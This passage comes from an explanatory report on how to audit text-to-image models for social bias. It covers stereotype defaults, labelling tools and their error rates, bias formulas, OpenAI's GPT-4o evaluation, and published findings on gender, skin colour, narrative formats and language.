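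On this set, 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral images showed the stereotype, 5% showed the anti-stereotype, and the rest showed neither. GPT-5.4, used as a second judge, labelled more images "neither", which gave figures of 37% and 3.5%. Dai and colleagues selected these prompts for having a stereotyped default, so the 52% is not a general rate of stereotyping. Some prompts also met the selection criterion by chance. When the researchers redrew 300 of the selected triplets with new seeds, the share leaning towards the stereotype fell from 87% to 61%. That was still far above the 8.7% among rejected triplets, so most of the defaults were real.

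The explicit prompts show how the default affects requests:

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All 3 | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

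Where the default was strongest, requests that agreed with it succeeded 97% of the time and requests against it 54%. The 97% is unsurprising, since the model already drew the stereotype without being asked. In the last column, anti-stereotype requests were no less successful where the default was strong, but they failed differently. Without a default, most failed images showed neither attribute, whereas with a strong one the model often drew the opposite of the request. Qwen-Image drew a man in every image sampled for "a woman mover". The gap in success rates was wider for Stable Diffusion 3, at 96% against 38%. Dai and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the default causes the failures.

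Twelve student volunteers from the research group checked 100 of the triplets. They recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of their judgements and rejected it in 7%. They also scored the images without knowing which prompt had produced each one, giving averages of 3.78 for stereotype images, 3.17 for neutral ones and 1.60 for anti-stereotype ones. Their ratings correlated with the two AI judges' at 0.76 and 0.78, but agreement was much weaker for attributes that are hard to see. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, the judges usually couldn't find either attribute, so a low default rate there doesn't show that a model avoids the stereotype.

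Dai and colleagues also ran the neutral prompts on three other models:

| Model | Images returned | Average stereotype score (0 to 5) | Images matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 3.16 | 98.2% |

Selecting prompts by Qwen-Image's defaults should, if anything, make the other models look better. GPT Image 2 still scored highest, which suggests that these models share many stereotypes and that following prompts accurately doesn't remove them.

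Finally, the researchers tested two fixes on Qwen-Image. One used a language model to rewrite the neutral prompt. The other, called steering, shifted the prompt's embedding away from the stereotype and towards its opposite. An image scored zero if it no longer matched the prompt, and otherwise scored higher the less stereotypical it was. The unmodified model averaged 27.4 out of 100. When the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, rewriting added 8.6 points and the best form of steering added 9.5. When the method had to look up the stereotype, it found the right one 40% of the time, and the best gain was 2.9 points. Rewriting without this information didn't help. A third judge, used on a subset, also rated the images as less stereotypical after the fixes, but its combined scores showed no significant gain. The larger gains therefore depend on which judge scores the images and on having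 the stereotype in advance, which a product usually wouldn't.

### When the system is a product

Because some products rewrite prompts, an auditor needs to find out what text the image model received. OpenAI's developer page *Image generation* says each revised prompt appears in the `revised_prompt` field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says developers can turn rewriting off for Imagen, but the software returns the rewritten text only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft provides no way to turn rewriting off for the older DALL·E 3, and the rewriting varies between calls.

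An auditor should save both the original and the rewritten version of every prompt. With rewriting on, the images show what users get, not the image model's own default. Images that share one rewritten prompt also resemble each other more than images from separate requests, so the auditor should send a new request for each image. Each request should be in a separate conversation because earlier turns can shape later images, as OpenAI explains in a guide for developers.

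A company may replace the image model partway through an audit, or change a rewriter or filter without renaming anything, so one sample can mix images from two systems. Suppose a system draws women in 20% of images before an update and 40% after it. An auditor who takes half the sample on each side will report 30%, which is wrong for both versions. If all the neutral prompts ran before the update and all the explicit ones after it, a comparison between them couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the update. Running the prompts in random order prevents this, and repeating a few fixed prompts every day can reveal when something changed. The auditor should also record the date and exact model name for every image.

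When a product personalises its images, an audit sample has to cover different users as well as different prompts. A chat product that remembers someone's job or country could use it to fill in details the prompt leaves out, so a new account shows only what new users get. To cover other users, an auditor needs many accounts with different histories. Generating more images from one account doesn't show how results vary between users, just as generating more from one prompt doesn't show how they vary between prompts.

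Refusals leave non-random gaps in the data. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, including 44% of those about race and 30% of those about religion. It refused "a bartender being described after taking a customer's order" all three times. Its stereotype score, the lowest of the four models, therefore comes from a different mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues also compared the models on 297 triplets for which every model had returned at least one image. Nano Banana 2 still scored lowest with the main judge, but a third judge gave Stable Diffusion 3 a lower score.

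Generating more images doesn't correct for refused requests. Suppose an auditor sends 100 requests, gets 79 images and finds women in 40 of them, or 51%. The true share would be 40% if the 21 missing images had all shown men, and 61% if they had all shown women. The auditor should report that range, along with the refusal rate for each group, because a user whose request is refused gets no image.

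## Labelling the images and computing a bias score

To report that a system drew women in 30% of its images, an auditor first needs a gender label for the person in each image, assigned by a human annotator or an automatic tool. Most automatic tools recognise men more reliably than women, so their errors don't cancel out. The auditor then turns the labels into a score, and the same images can look badly skewed or nearly balanced depending on the formula.

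### What a label refers to

A generated person has no identity or ancestry, so a label can only record how viewers perceive the figure. "Accuracy" in this field therefore means agreement with human raters or with the prompt. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) labels only perceived gender and race, and its annotators could answer "Other" or "Can't answer".

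Some scholars object to any guessing of gender from appearance. Dong and Wang (2026) accept this objection in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They consider every such guess to some degree illegitimate, because it limits people's freedom to determine their own gender. But they argue that a count of guessed labels can still validly measure discrimination against people who are seen as women, because that discrimination depends on perception. Such a count can't measure discrimination against people for being transgender or non-binary.

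Dong and Wang argue that guessed gender labels reinforce a restrictive system of categories even if the person in the image doesn't exist and nobody is misgendered. They would allow such labels only where the benefit is real and no reasonable alternative exists. Audits of generated images meet the second condition more easily than most, since nobody can ask the people depicted how they identify.

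Adding a "non-binary" option to the labelling tool barely helps. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), an AI judge with that option used it for 332 of 5.7 million figures, or about one in 17,000. Being non-binary has no fixed look, so this count doesn't show how many non-binary people the models drew. An auditor should report "perceived women" and "perceived men", keep a separate count of unclear figures, and make no claim about the non-binary share. Prompts that name the identity are more informative. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) examined how image models misrepresent trans and non-binary people and how those communities want to be shown.

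Race labels have a similar problem with people of mixed ancestry, since most classifiers assign each face to a single category. Some researchers drop the categories that classifiers confuse most. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces for this reason. That makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves two large groups out of the audit. When several people label each image, the auditor can instead publish how their answers split, so a face that three raters called Latino and two called White isn't recorded simply as Latino.

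### Human annotators

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each label 79% of images "man" at random will agree on 67% of the images. If they instead look at the images and agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.85. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

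Annotators agree well on perceived gender and a little less on race. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labelled images of five occupations and reached a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. Their agreement was highest, at 0.88, on whether the image matched a known stereotype of the job. Two annotators reached 0.86 for gender in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, but they found 12.5% of the 6,000 images unclear because these showed no face, no person or several people.

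Generated images are often easy to label by gender. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 images of hospital staff by hand and found no androgynous figures, because the models gave nearly everyone strongly marked sexual characteristics. This is itself a stereotype, but counting men and women would not reveal it.

### Classifiers and AI judges

Hand labelling is too slow for very large audits, so most of them use software. A face classifier such as FairFace finds a face and returns a gender, a race and an age range. CLIP, a more general model, scores how well an image matches a phrase, so an auditor can check whether "a man" or "a woman" fits better. An AI judge can answer a written question about the picture.

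*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* compares seven existing tools and a new one, CLIP-Enhance, against the hand labels. CLIP-Enhance crops the main figure and discards images that have no clear face or show several people.

| Tool | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Clear images kept | Unclear images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% |
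| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 98.9% | 15.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 66.2% | 45.1% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% |

Every tool recognised men more often than women. High labelling accuracy also didn't guarantee an accurate bias score. CLIP-Prob made the fewest labelling mistakes, but only because it discarded four in five of the clear images. The remaining images were unrepresentative, and it overstated one model's bias by 27%. Plain CLIP discards no images, so it will assign a gender even when an image shows an empty room.

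FairFace does better in tests where researchers request a particular kind of person and check whether the label matches. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which used 100 images from eight models for each combination of gender, race and age group, FairFace's gender labels were nearly perfect, and it reliably distinguished Asian from White faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* also found close agreement between FairFace, CLIP and a third tool, DeepFace, with kappas of 0.85 or more. But a request for "a young Asian female" may produce a more typical, easily labelled face than a neutral prompt, so these tests probably overstate how reliable the tools are.

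Real photographs are harder to label. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of web images used in training, built a race classifier that was 87.4% accurate on its test set. The classifier confused the same groups that human annotators confused with each other, so part of its measured error is disagreement about the categories.

An AI judge can be very good at answering simple questions about images. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a judge decided whether each picture showed a man, and a human rater agreed on 135 of 140 images (kappa = 0.92). Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous figures, such as people with obscured faces, which the human was more willing to guess about. The wording matters because "not a man" covers both women and figures whose gender is unclear.

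AI judges are less reliable when the question is a matter of degree. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three AI judges which of two images showed a value more strongly. The AI judges agreed with each other fairly well, at a kappa of 0.55, but the best one reached only 0.30 with the human majority. People rated the two images about the same in half of the 60 pairs, whereas the majority of AI judges did so in five. Two AI judges that agree may therefore share a mistake. The judges that Dai and colleagues used also did worse on attributes that are hard to see.

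The most damaging labelling errors follow the stereotype under study. If a judge sees a masked figure in an operating theatre and guesses "man" because most surgeons are men, it adds its own bias to the count. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests for this by showing four models faceless figures in 15 occupations and asking them to describe the person or guess the gender. An auditor should let the judge answer "can't tell", and should check by hand the labels on some images of women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones.

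### Comparing images without categories

An auditor can avoid labelling individuals by comparing the embeddings that a model such as CLIP computes from each image. The auditor generates one set of images for "a doctor", one for "a man doctor" and one for "a woman doctor", then measures whether the "a doctor" images are more similar to the "a man doctor" set or the "a woman doctor" set. Because each embedding represents the whole image, this comparison can pick up differences in clothing, pose and background as well as faces.

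The score shows which gender the images are closer to, but it has no natural unit. An average similarity of 0.82 to the men and 0.74 to the women suggests a male default, but it doesn't measure how many of the doctors look like men, so an auditor can't compare it with a workforce figure. The encoder's own associations also affect the score. If the encoder places hospital corridors closer to "man" than to "woman", a picture of an empty corridor will score as male.

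Clustering sorts images into groups that nobody has named in advance. This can reveal unexpected patterns, such as one type of face that dominates the images for every prompt. Someone still has to look at each cluster and say what it contains. Dong and Wang point out that treating a cluster, or a visible proxy such as long hair, as a stand-in for women is still gender prediction.

### Correcting a share for labelling errors

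Suppose a tool labels 21% of a system's images as women. A hand check shows that it labels 90% of women and 95% of men correctly, so it mistakes 5% of men for women. If *p* is the true share of women, then:

observed share = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.21 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.188, or about 19%

In a thousand images, that means about 188 women and 812 men. The tool correctly labels 169 of the women but also labels 41 of the men as women, giving a count of 210 women. The count is too high even though the tool is worse at recognising women, because there are many more men to mislabel.

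With FairFace's error rates from the table above, the same 21% would become 23%, so the correction can raise or lower the estimate. It is also sensitive to the error rate for the larger group. If the tool labelled 93% of men correctly instead of 95%, the corrected estimate would drop from 19% to 17%. The correction also increases the margin of error, because it divides it by 0.85. With 400 images, a margin of 4.0 points becomes 4.7, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

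Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction against hand labels. They used CLIP to label images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual". The raw share of women was 20.3%, the corrected share 18.7% and the hand-labelled share 18.6%. Calculating the correction from their published, rounded accuracies would give 18.3%, which is still much closer to the hand-labelled share than the raw share is. Changing "an individual" to "a person" in the prompt raised the hand-labelled share to 54.8%, so the wording affected the result far more than the labelling error did.

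Weaker classifiers can hide most of a skew. One that correctly recognised 80% of women and 92% of men labelled 53.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, as women. The hand-labelled share was 64.2%, and the correction gave 63.6%. Teo and colleagues also point out that some published improvements in fairness, of about 0.3% to 2.4%, are smaller than the measurement errors they found, so a small reported gain may only reflect classifier error.

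The formula assumes that error rates are the same in the audit as in the hand check. These rates may differ if the tool misses women in hard hats more often than women in dresses. The auditor should therefore hand-label a random sample of the audit's own images and check each important prompt separately.

### Five formulas on twenty images

Suppose a system produces 20 images for the prompt "a GP", and the checked labels show 15 men and 5 women. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25. In the formulas below, *p* is a group's share of the images, *q* is its share in the reference distribution, *k* is the number of groups, and Σ is the sum over the groups.

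| Measure | Formula | Against equal shares | Against UK GPs (57.7% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares | *p*(men) − *p*(women) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|*p* − *q*\| | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence, in bits | Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Normalised Shannon entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *k* | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Difference in shares is the easiest to explain, and its sign shows which group has the larger share. Total variation distance is the share of images that would have to change to match the reference. Here, five of the 15 images of men would have to show women instead to reach equal shares, so the distance is 5/20, or 0.25. Total variation distance works for any number of groups, so it is usually the best main score to report.

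KL divergence penalises large departures more heavily, but it has no everyday meaning. It also becomes infinite if the images include a group whose reference share is zero. Papers need to state the base of the logarithm, since a divergence of 0.19 in base 2 is the same as 0.13 in natural logarithms.

Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups, from 0 when all the images belong to one group to 1 when the groups are equal. It doesn't depend on the reference or the direction of the skew, so a set with 15 women and 5 men also scores 0.81, although it would be much closer to the British workforce.

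The fifth measure, an amplification ratio, requires a count from the training data. If 60% of the training images of GPs showed men, the ratio for men would be 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, and anything above 1 is amplification. The ratio can hide large effects when the training data is already skewed. If men appear in 90% of the training images and 99% of the generated ones, the ratio for men is only 1.1, even though the share of women has fallen from 10% to 1%. Also reporting the ratio for women, which is 0.1, makes this drop visible.

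Measures that ignore the sign of the difference also make small samples look biased. A system that draws men and women with equal probability will rarely return exactly ten of each in 20 images. Its absolute difference in shares will average about 0.18, so an auditor who averages this measure over many 20-image prompts should compare the result with 0.18, not zero. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.75 on a measure of this kind in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, far above what chance would produce.

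Combining several measures into one tends to give a worse bias score. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) averages three terms: the difference in shares, one minus entropy, and a count of stereotyped words in captions. With two genders, the first two terms measure the same skew, so it counts twice. On the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital", Stable Diffusion 1.5 got a near-perfect 0.06. But masks and gowns hid the gender in 42% of its images, and 24% showed men, which leaves 34% showing women. The true share of women could be anything from 34% to 76%. Jaiswal and colleagues recognise that the low score came from the masks rather than from fairness.

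The paper's "bias amplification" measure can't detect amplification, because it adds up each group's distance from an equal share and uses no training data. The paper still interprets any value above 1 as amplification. One model scores 1.15 for its images of doctors, which is possible only if the formula counts "unknown" as a third gender that should fill a third of the images. Gemini's score is reported as 0.00, but its doctors were all women, so the formula gives at least 1. An auditor can catch errors like these by publishing the raw counts beside every score.

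### OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o images

OpenAI published a bias evaluation with its image generator for GPT-4o in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company ran neutral prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", generated 20 images for each, and compared the results with those of its older model, DALL·E 3. These are the figures for prompts about single individuals:

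| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts with mixed gender | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with mixed race | 52% | 85% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with mixed skin tone | 61% | 96% |

The entropy of 0.27 is most likely an average over prompts, most of which produced nearly all men or nearly all women. A 79/21 split would have an entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI says it computed the shares prompt by prompt, but the document doesn't spell out the averaging. The other figures support this explanation. If 54% of prompts returned only one gender, their entropy was zero, so the remaining 46% must have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of a prompt where about three of the 20 images show the less common gender.

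Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", gave quite different results. Of the people GPT-4o drew for these prompts, 56% were men. That split has an entropy of 0.99, and the reported figure was 0.95, so the typical group prompt was almost as balanced as the total. A user who asks for three workers is much more likely to see both genders than one who asks for a single worker several times.

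"Mixed" is a generous standard, because a prompt counts if at least one of its 20 images differs from the majority. If a prompt yields women 5% of the time, the chance of at least one woman in 20 images is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 images the chance would be over 99%, although the system would be no fairer. If every prompt produced the less common gender 3% of the time, a system would score about 46%, the same as GPT-4o, though its entropy would be lower than GPT-4o's, at about 0.19.

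The race score can improve even when a group's share of individuals falls. Race entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and Black people rose from 0% to 19% of individuals, but East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% and Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%. Neither model's figures show any people in the darkest of the four skin-tone categories.

OpenAI cites FairFace for race and the Monk scale, a set of ten reference tones, for skin. It doesn't report the number of prompts, a gender classifier or any labelling error rates. If its gender labels had the 90% and 95% accuracies of the earlier example, GPT-4o's share of women would be 19% and DALL·E 3's about 11%. The gain over DALL·E 3 would remain, provided the labeller made the same kinds of error on both models' images.

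A system could raise all its diversity scores by inserting varied people everywhere, including where variety would be inaccurate. OpenAI therefore ran a separate test on prompts such as "The founding fathers", where it expected no variation. The images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL·E 3. The company considers the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from each other. GPT-4o's remaining 3% could be labelling error, since a perfect system would score 97% if the classifier misread 3% of faces.

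The test also included the prompt "A stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI again expected a uniform result. This expectation is harder to defend than the one for the founding fathers, because people in India vary widely in appearance, and so do stereotypes of them. A high score on this prompt means only that the images matched what OpenAI expected.

The evaluation is good evidence that GPT-4o's defaults were more varied than DALL·E 3's, but weak evidence that they were fair. OpenAI partly acknowledges this by declining to name a correct balance. A table of results for each prompt would be the most useful addition, because readers could then see whether the doctors were all men and the nurses all women.

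### Beyond the face

Counting men and women doesn't show how each group is portrayed. Of the 38 methods that Luna and colleagues catalogued, 26 use images that show little besides a face, and only one counts objects.

An auditor can check for bias in the objects a model depicts by generating matching sets of images for "a woman doctor" and "a man doctor", running a detector that lists the objects in each image, and comparing how often each object appears in the two sets. If a stethoscope appears with 90% of the men and 70% of the women, the difference is 20 percentage points. The same comparison works for clothing, rooms, facial expressions and who stands at the front. If the auditor tests 200 kinds of object at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will differ by chance alone, so the auditor should choose the important ones in advance or confirm any unexpected difference on new images.

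Labelling sexualised content needs more care because the detectors can be biased too. If a detector flags 8% of the women and 2% of the men, either the model sexualises women or the detector scores a woman's bare shoulders as more sexual than a man's. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by asking people to rate a sample of flagged and unflagged images under one written standard.

Cultural prompts need separate scores for accuracy and variety. Jaiswal and colleagues prompted Gemini with "People celebrating a festival in India". All the images contained correct cultural markers, but they repeatedly showed Holi and Diwali, two of the country's many festivals. They would have received a perfect accuracy score despite this lack of variety. There were only 15 images, so the finding is a reason to investigate further, not an estimate of Gemini's usual output.

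### Showing the result to the public

Few people will read a table of entropies, so Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) present an audit as portraits in *GLEaN*. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate many images for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". Software discarded faces that were turned or tilted and lined up the eyes in the rest. It then took the median value of every pixel across each prompt's images, which produced one slightly blurred face per prompt.

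A classifier labelled only six of the 40 portraits as women, and portraits for criminal and marginalised identities had darker skin than those for white-collar jobs. Each portrait is a median, which follows the majority, so a prompt that returned 60% men could produce a portrait almost as masculine as one that returned 95%. The six portraits therefore don't mean that 15% of the images showed women.

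The emotion classifier also gave the darker faces higher anger scores. That could be a bias in the image model, but the classifier may be scoring dark skin as anger. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may also be biased.

In a test of the portraits, 291 Americans saw either the portraits or a data table of the same results. Both groups recognised the gender and skin-tone biases, and their trust in AI images fell by similar amounts. People spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table, and reported about the same level of understanding. The table scored slightly higher on three questions about how well the format communicated, but the differences were not statistically significant.

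The portraits save time without obviously reducing understanding, at least for a simple message about one model. Their main weakness is that they hide variation, along with clothing, objects and setting. Without an explanation, a dark-skinned composite captioned "a felon" could also reinforce the stereotype it is meant to expose. A grid of 20 randomly chosen images with the counts underneath would take more space but would show how much the images vary.

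## What bias audits have found

Later audits followed the pattern of three studies from 2023. *Easily accessible text-to-image generation amplifies demographic stereotypes at large scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues) found that simple prompts to Stable Diffusion produced racial, gender and class stereotypes, some of them more extreme than the real differences between groups. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with DALL·E 2 and found that their images of jobs broadly followed American workforce figures but showed too few people from marginalised groups. *Social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* (Naik and Nushi) found that images generated from neutral job prompts largely left out some groups.

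*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and Derdenger, 2024) found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 were all biased against women and African Americans in their images of occupations, though to different degrees. The women in these images also looked younger and smiled more, while the men looked older and more often had neutral or angry expressions.

Early audits concentrated on gender, mostly gender at work. Only six of the 36 papers reviewed in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covered more than two genders. Later audits have used other kinds of prompt, and some results have changed.

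### Gender without a job title

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, left the occupation out. They asked DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person, and generated 64 images of each. Half the images date from early March 2025 and half from four weeks later, which made it less likely that a brief change in one system would decide the result. They preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their predictions in advance. One prediction was that "person" would produce more men than women, but the opposite happened:

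| Share of women | DALL·E 3 | SDXL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| "warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| "competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Adding "competent" to the prompt raised the share of men in the images from 27% to 77%, while adding "warm" changed it very little. With "competent", SDXL went from generating mostly women to generating none in 64 images, although with so few images the true share of women could be as high as 5%. Women made up 56% of the images across all three prompts, so pooling the results would hide these shifts.

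Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women in images of a "person" may come from developers' efforts to correct earlier bias. That is possible, but the company they cite for such efforts is OpenAI, whose DALL·E 3 was the one model near 50%, and the surplus came from the other two models. Another possible explanation is that portrait photographs on the web show more women than other photographs do. The study can't separate the two explanations because all the prompts were for portraits.

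Weinmann and colleagues used the other 768 images, generated from prompts for "a man" or "a woman", to compare how each gender appeared. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Earlier research linked smaller faces to viewers paying more attention to a person's body and less to their mind. Women also tilted their heads more (7.7 degrees, against 5.6 for men), a posture that psychologists associate with low dominance. A two-degree difference is too small to notice in a single portrait, so any harm would have to come from seeing many of them.

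DALL·E 3 had the most even split for "person" but also the largest gender differences in face size and head tilt. SDXL showed no difference in face size, and Midjourney showed none in head tilt.

The finding on smiles is less secure. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count who smiled, but everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's images and almost no one did in Midjourney's. So they measured the curve of the lips instead, and found broader smiles on women in the two models that generated smiling people. They chose this measure after seeing the images, so it wasn't part of the preregistered test.

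*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* used an automated search for prompts that produce skewed images and found other gender defaults unrelated to occupation. The model usually drew a person playing music as a man, and it was more likely to draw a woman when the prompt included the colour pink, a child or reading.

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) also studied occupations, with both people and software judging the images. They generated 21,140 images with five models, using prompts in several languages, and compared them with German employment statistics. The results confirmed systematic bias, but the standard bias measures agreed only partly with users' ratings, so an auditor who wants to know whether people will find a set of images biased has to ask them.

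### Skin colour and class

Mentioning family income in a prompt changes the skin colour of the people in the image. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked three commercial models for identity-card portraits of workers in 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once from a low-income one. They also ran a second version of each prompt that specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup, which brought the total to just over 2,500 usable portraits. They had an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, match each face to the ten-step Monk scale, on which 1 is the lightest tone, and counted steps 1 to 5 as light.

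| Model | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average shift for low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 84% | 1.5 steps darker |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 98% | 60% | 1.6 steps darker |
| Grok 2 Image | 91% | 65% | 0.8 steps darker |

Across all three models, light-skinned people made up 96.4% of the high-income portraits and 69.4% of the low-income ones. About nine in ten of the dark-skinned people came from prompts that described them as poor. The choice of jobs can't explain the gap, because every job appears equally often with each income. The stricter prompts narrowed the gap slightly in all three models, but not by enough to rule out chance.

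The ranking of the models depends on how the auditor measures the skin-tone gap between high-income and low-income faces. Gemini had the smallest drop in the share of light-skinned faces, 16 percentage points against Grok's 26, but its average shift in skin tone was nearly twice as large as Grok's. Gemini's high-income faces were so light, at 2.9 on average, that most of its low-income faces still counted as light despite the large shift. Grok's high-income faces averaged 4.3, so a smaller shift put many of its low-income faces in the dark category. Reporting only "light" and "dark" can therefore reverse the comparison.

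The judge's errors weaken the result but probably don't invalidate it. On real photographs with known skin tones, its ratings were off by an average of 0.9 steps. It did better than the 60 volunteers who took the same test, sorting 81% of photographs into the correct one of three broad bands, compared with 59% for the volunteers. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits. But if the judge rates the same face as darker when the clothes look poor, that would widen the measured gap, and the test on real photographs didn't check for this.

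Maurya and colleagues conclude that the models "encode and amplify" stereotypes, but their experiment supports only "encode." It shows that the models strongly associate darker skin with lower income, an association that also exists in many real societies. Because they deliberately set no reference distribution, the experiment does not show whether the models' association is stronger than the one in the world or in the training data.

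### Photographs, storyboards and comics

Most audits use prompts for a single photograph. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares photographs with storyboards and four-panel comics. Each of its 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, describes two people without saying which of them plays a certain role. For example, a truck driver and an optometrist are present, and one of them fails to help. The researchers recorded whether each image gave the role to the person the stereotype would suggest, to the other person, or to neither. Only one researcher labelled each image, but in a trial on 390 images the researchers' labels agreed almost perfectly.

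Four commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, followed stereotypes in 25.9% of the photographs they generated. This rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues take this to mean that narrative formats amplify stereotypes.

Their results for each model point to a different explanation. These are the averages for the four:

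| Format | Followed the stereotype | Reversed it | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, both languages | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Comics, English prompts | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Comics, Korean prompts | 46% | 34% | 19% |

A photograph can show two people together without indicating that either has failed, but a comic has to tell a story, so somebody must fail. Comics therefore either matched or reversed the stereotype far more often than photographs did. Both kinds of image became more common, but reversals increased more. Among the photographs that did one or the other, about 70% matched the stereotype. In English-language comics, matches were only slightly more common than reversals.

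The stories also contained bias that a count of roles would miss. The truck driver failed to help out of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist failed because of a heavy workload. A blind person relied on others for practical help with daily tasks, whereas a female nurse depended on them emotionally, and sometimes on a man. Some captions rejected the stereotype, for example by stating that people of any body shape eat vegetables, but the drawings kept the same visual associations.

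A small extension to video used 24 clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. The truck driver was again often the incompetent one, and Veo added canned laughter when he failed. In the clips about reliance, however, the dependent person was often the nurse rather than the blind person, which reversed the stereotype being tested.

These results matter more as products generate more than single images. Images 2.0 can produce several images from one prompt, and OpenAI added animated GIFs in Images 2.6.

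### Disability, nationality and language

Models tend to use symbols to show invisible traits in a single picture. In the photographs that Park and colleagues collected, purple hair stood for mental illness and headphones for autism. A cross marked a Christian, and a white shirt and tie marked a Mormon. North Korean defectors repeatedly appeared in worn-out or military-looking clothes. The study had only ten prompts per category in each language, so its observations describe how models depict such groups without estimating how often each depiction occurs.

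Korean prompts produced stereotyped images 7.2 points more often than English ones. They also led to problems that have little to do with stereotypes. Models wrote captions in English or mixed Korean with Japanese, set scenes in Western surroundings, or filled them with old-fashioned East Asian imagery. A prompt for a person in "a designer dress" sometimes produced a wedding dress. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2025) tested several languages and concluded that multilingual text-to-image generation magnifies gender stereotypes.

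Naik and Nushi (2023) found that everyday scenes generated without naming a country mostly looked like those generated for the United States and Germany. In *ViSAGe*, which covered 135 nationalities, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) found that attributes people stereotypically link to a nationality were about three times as likely as other attributes to appear in images of that nationality.

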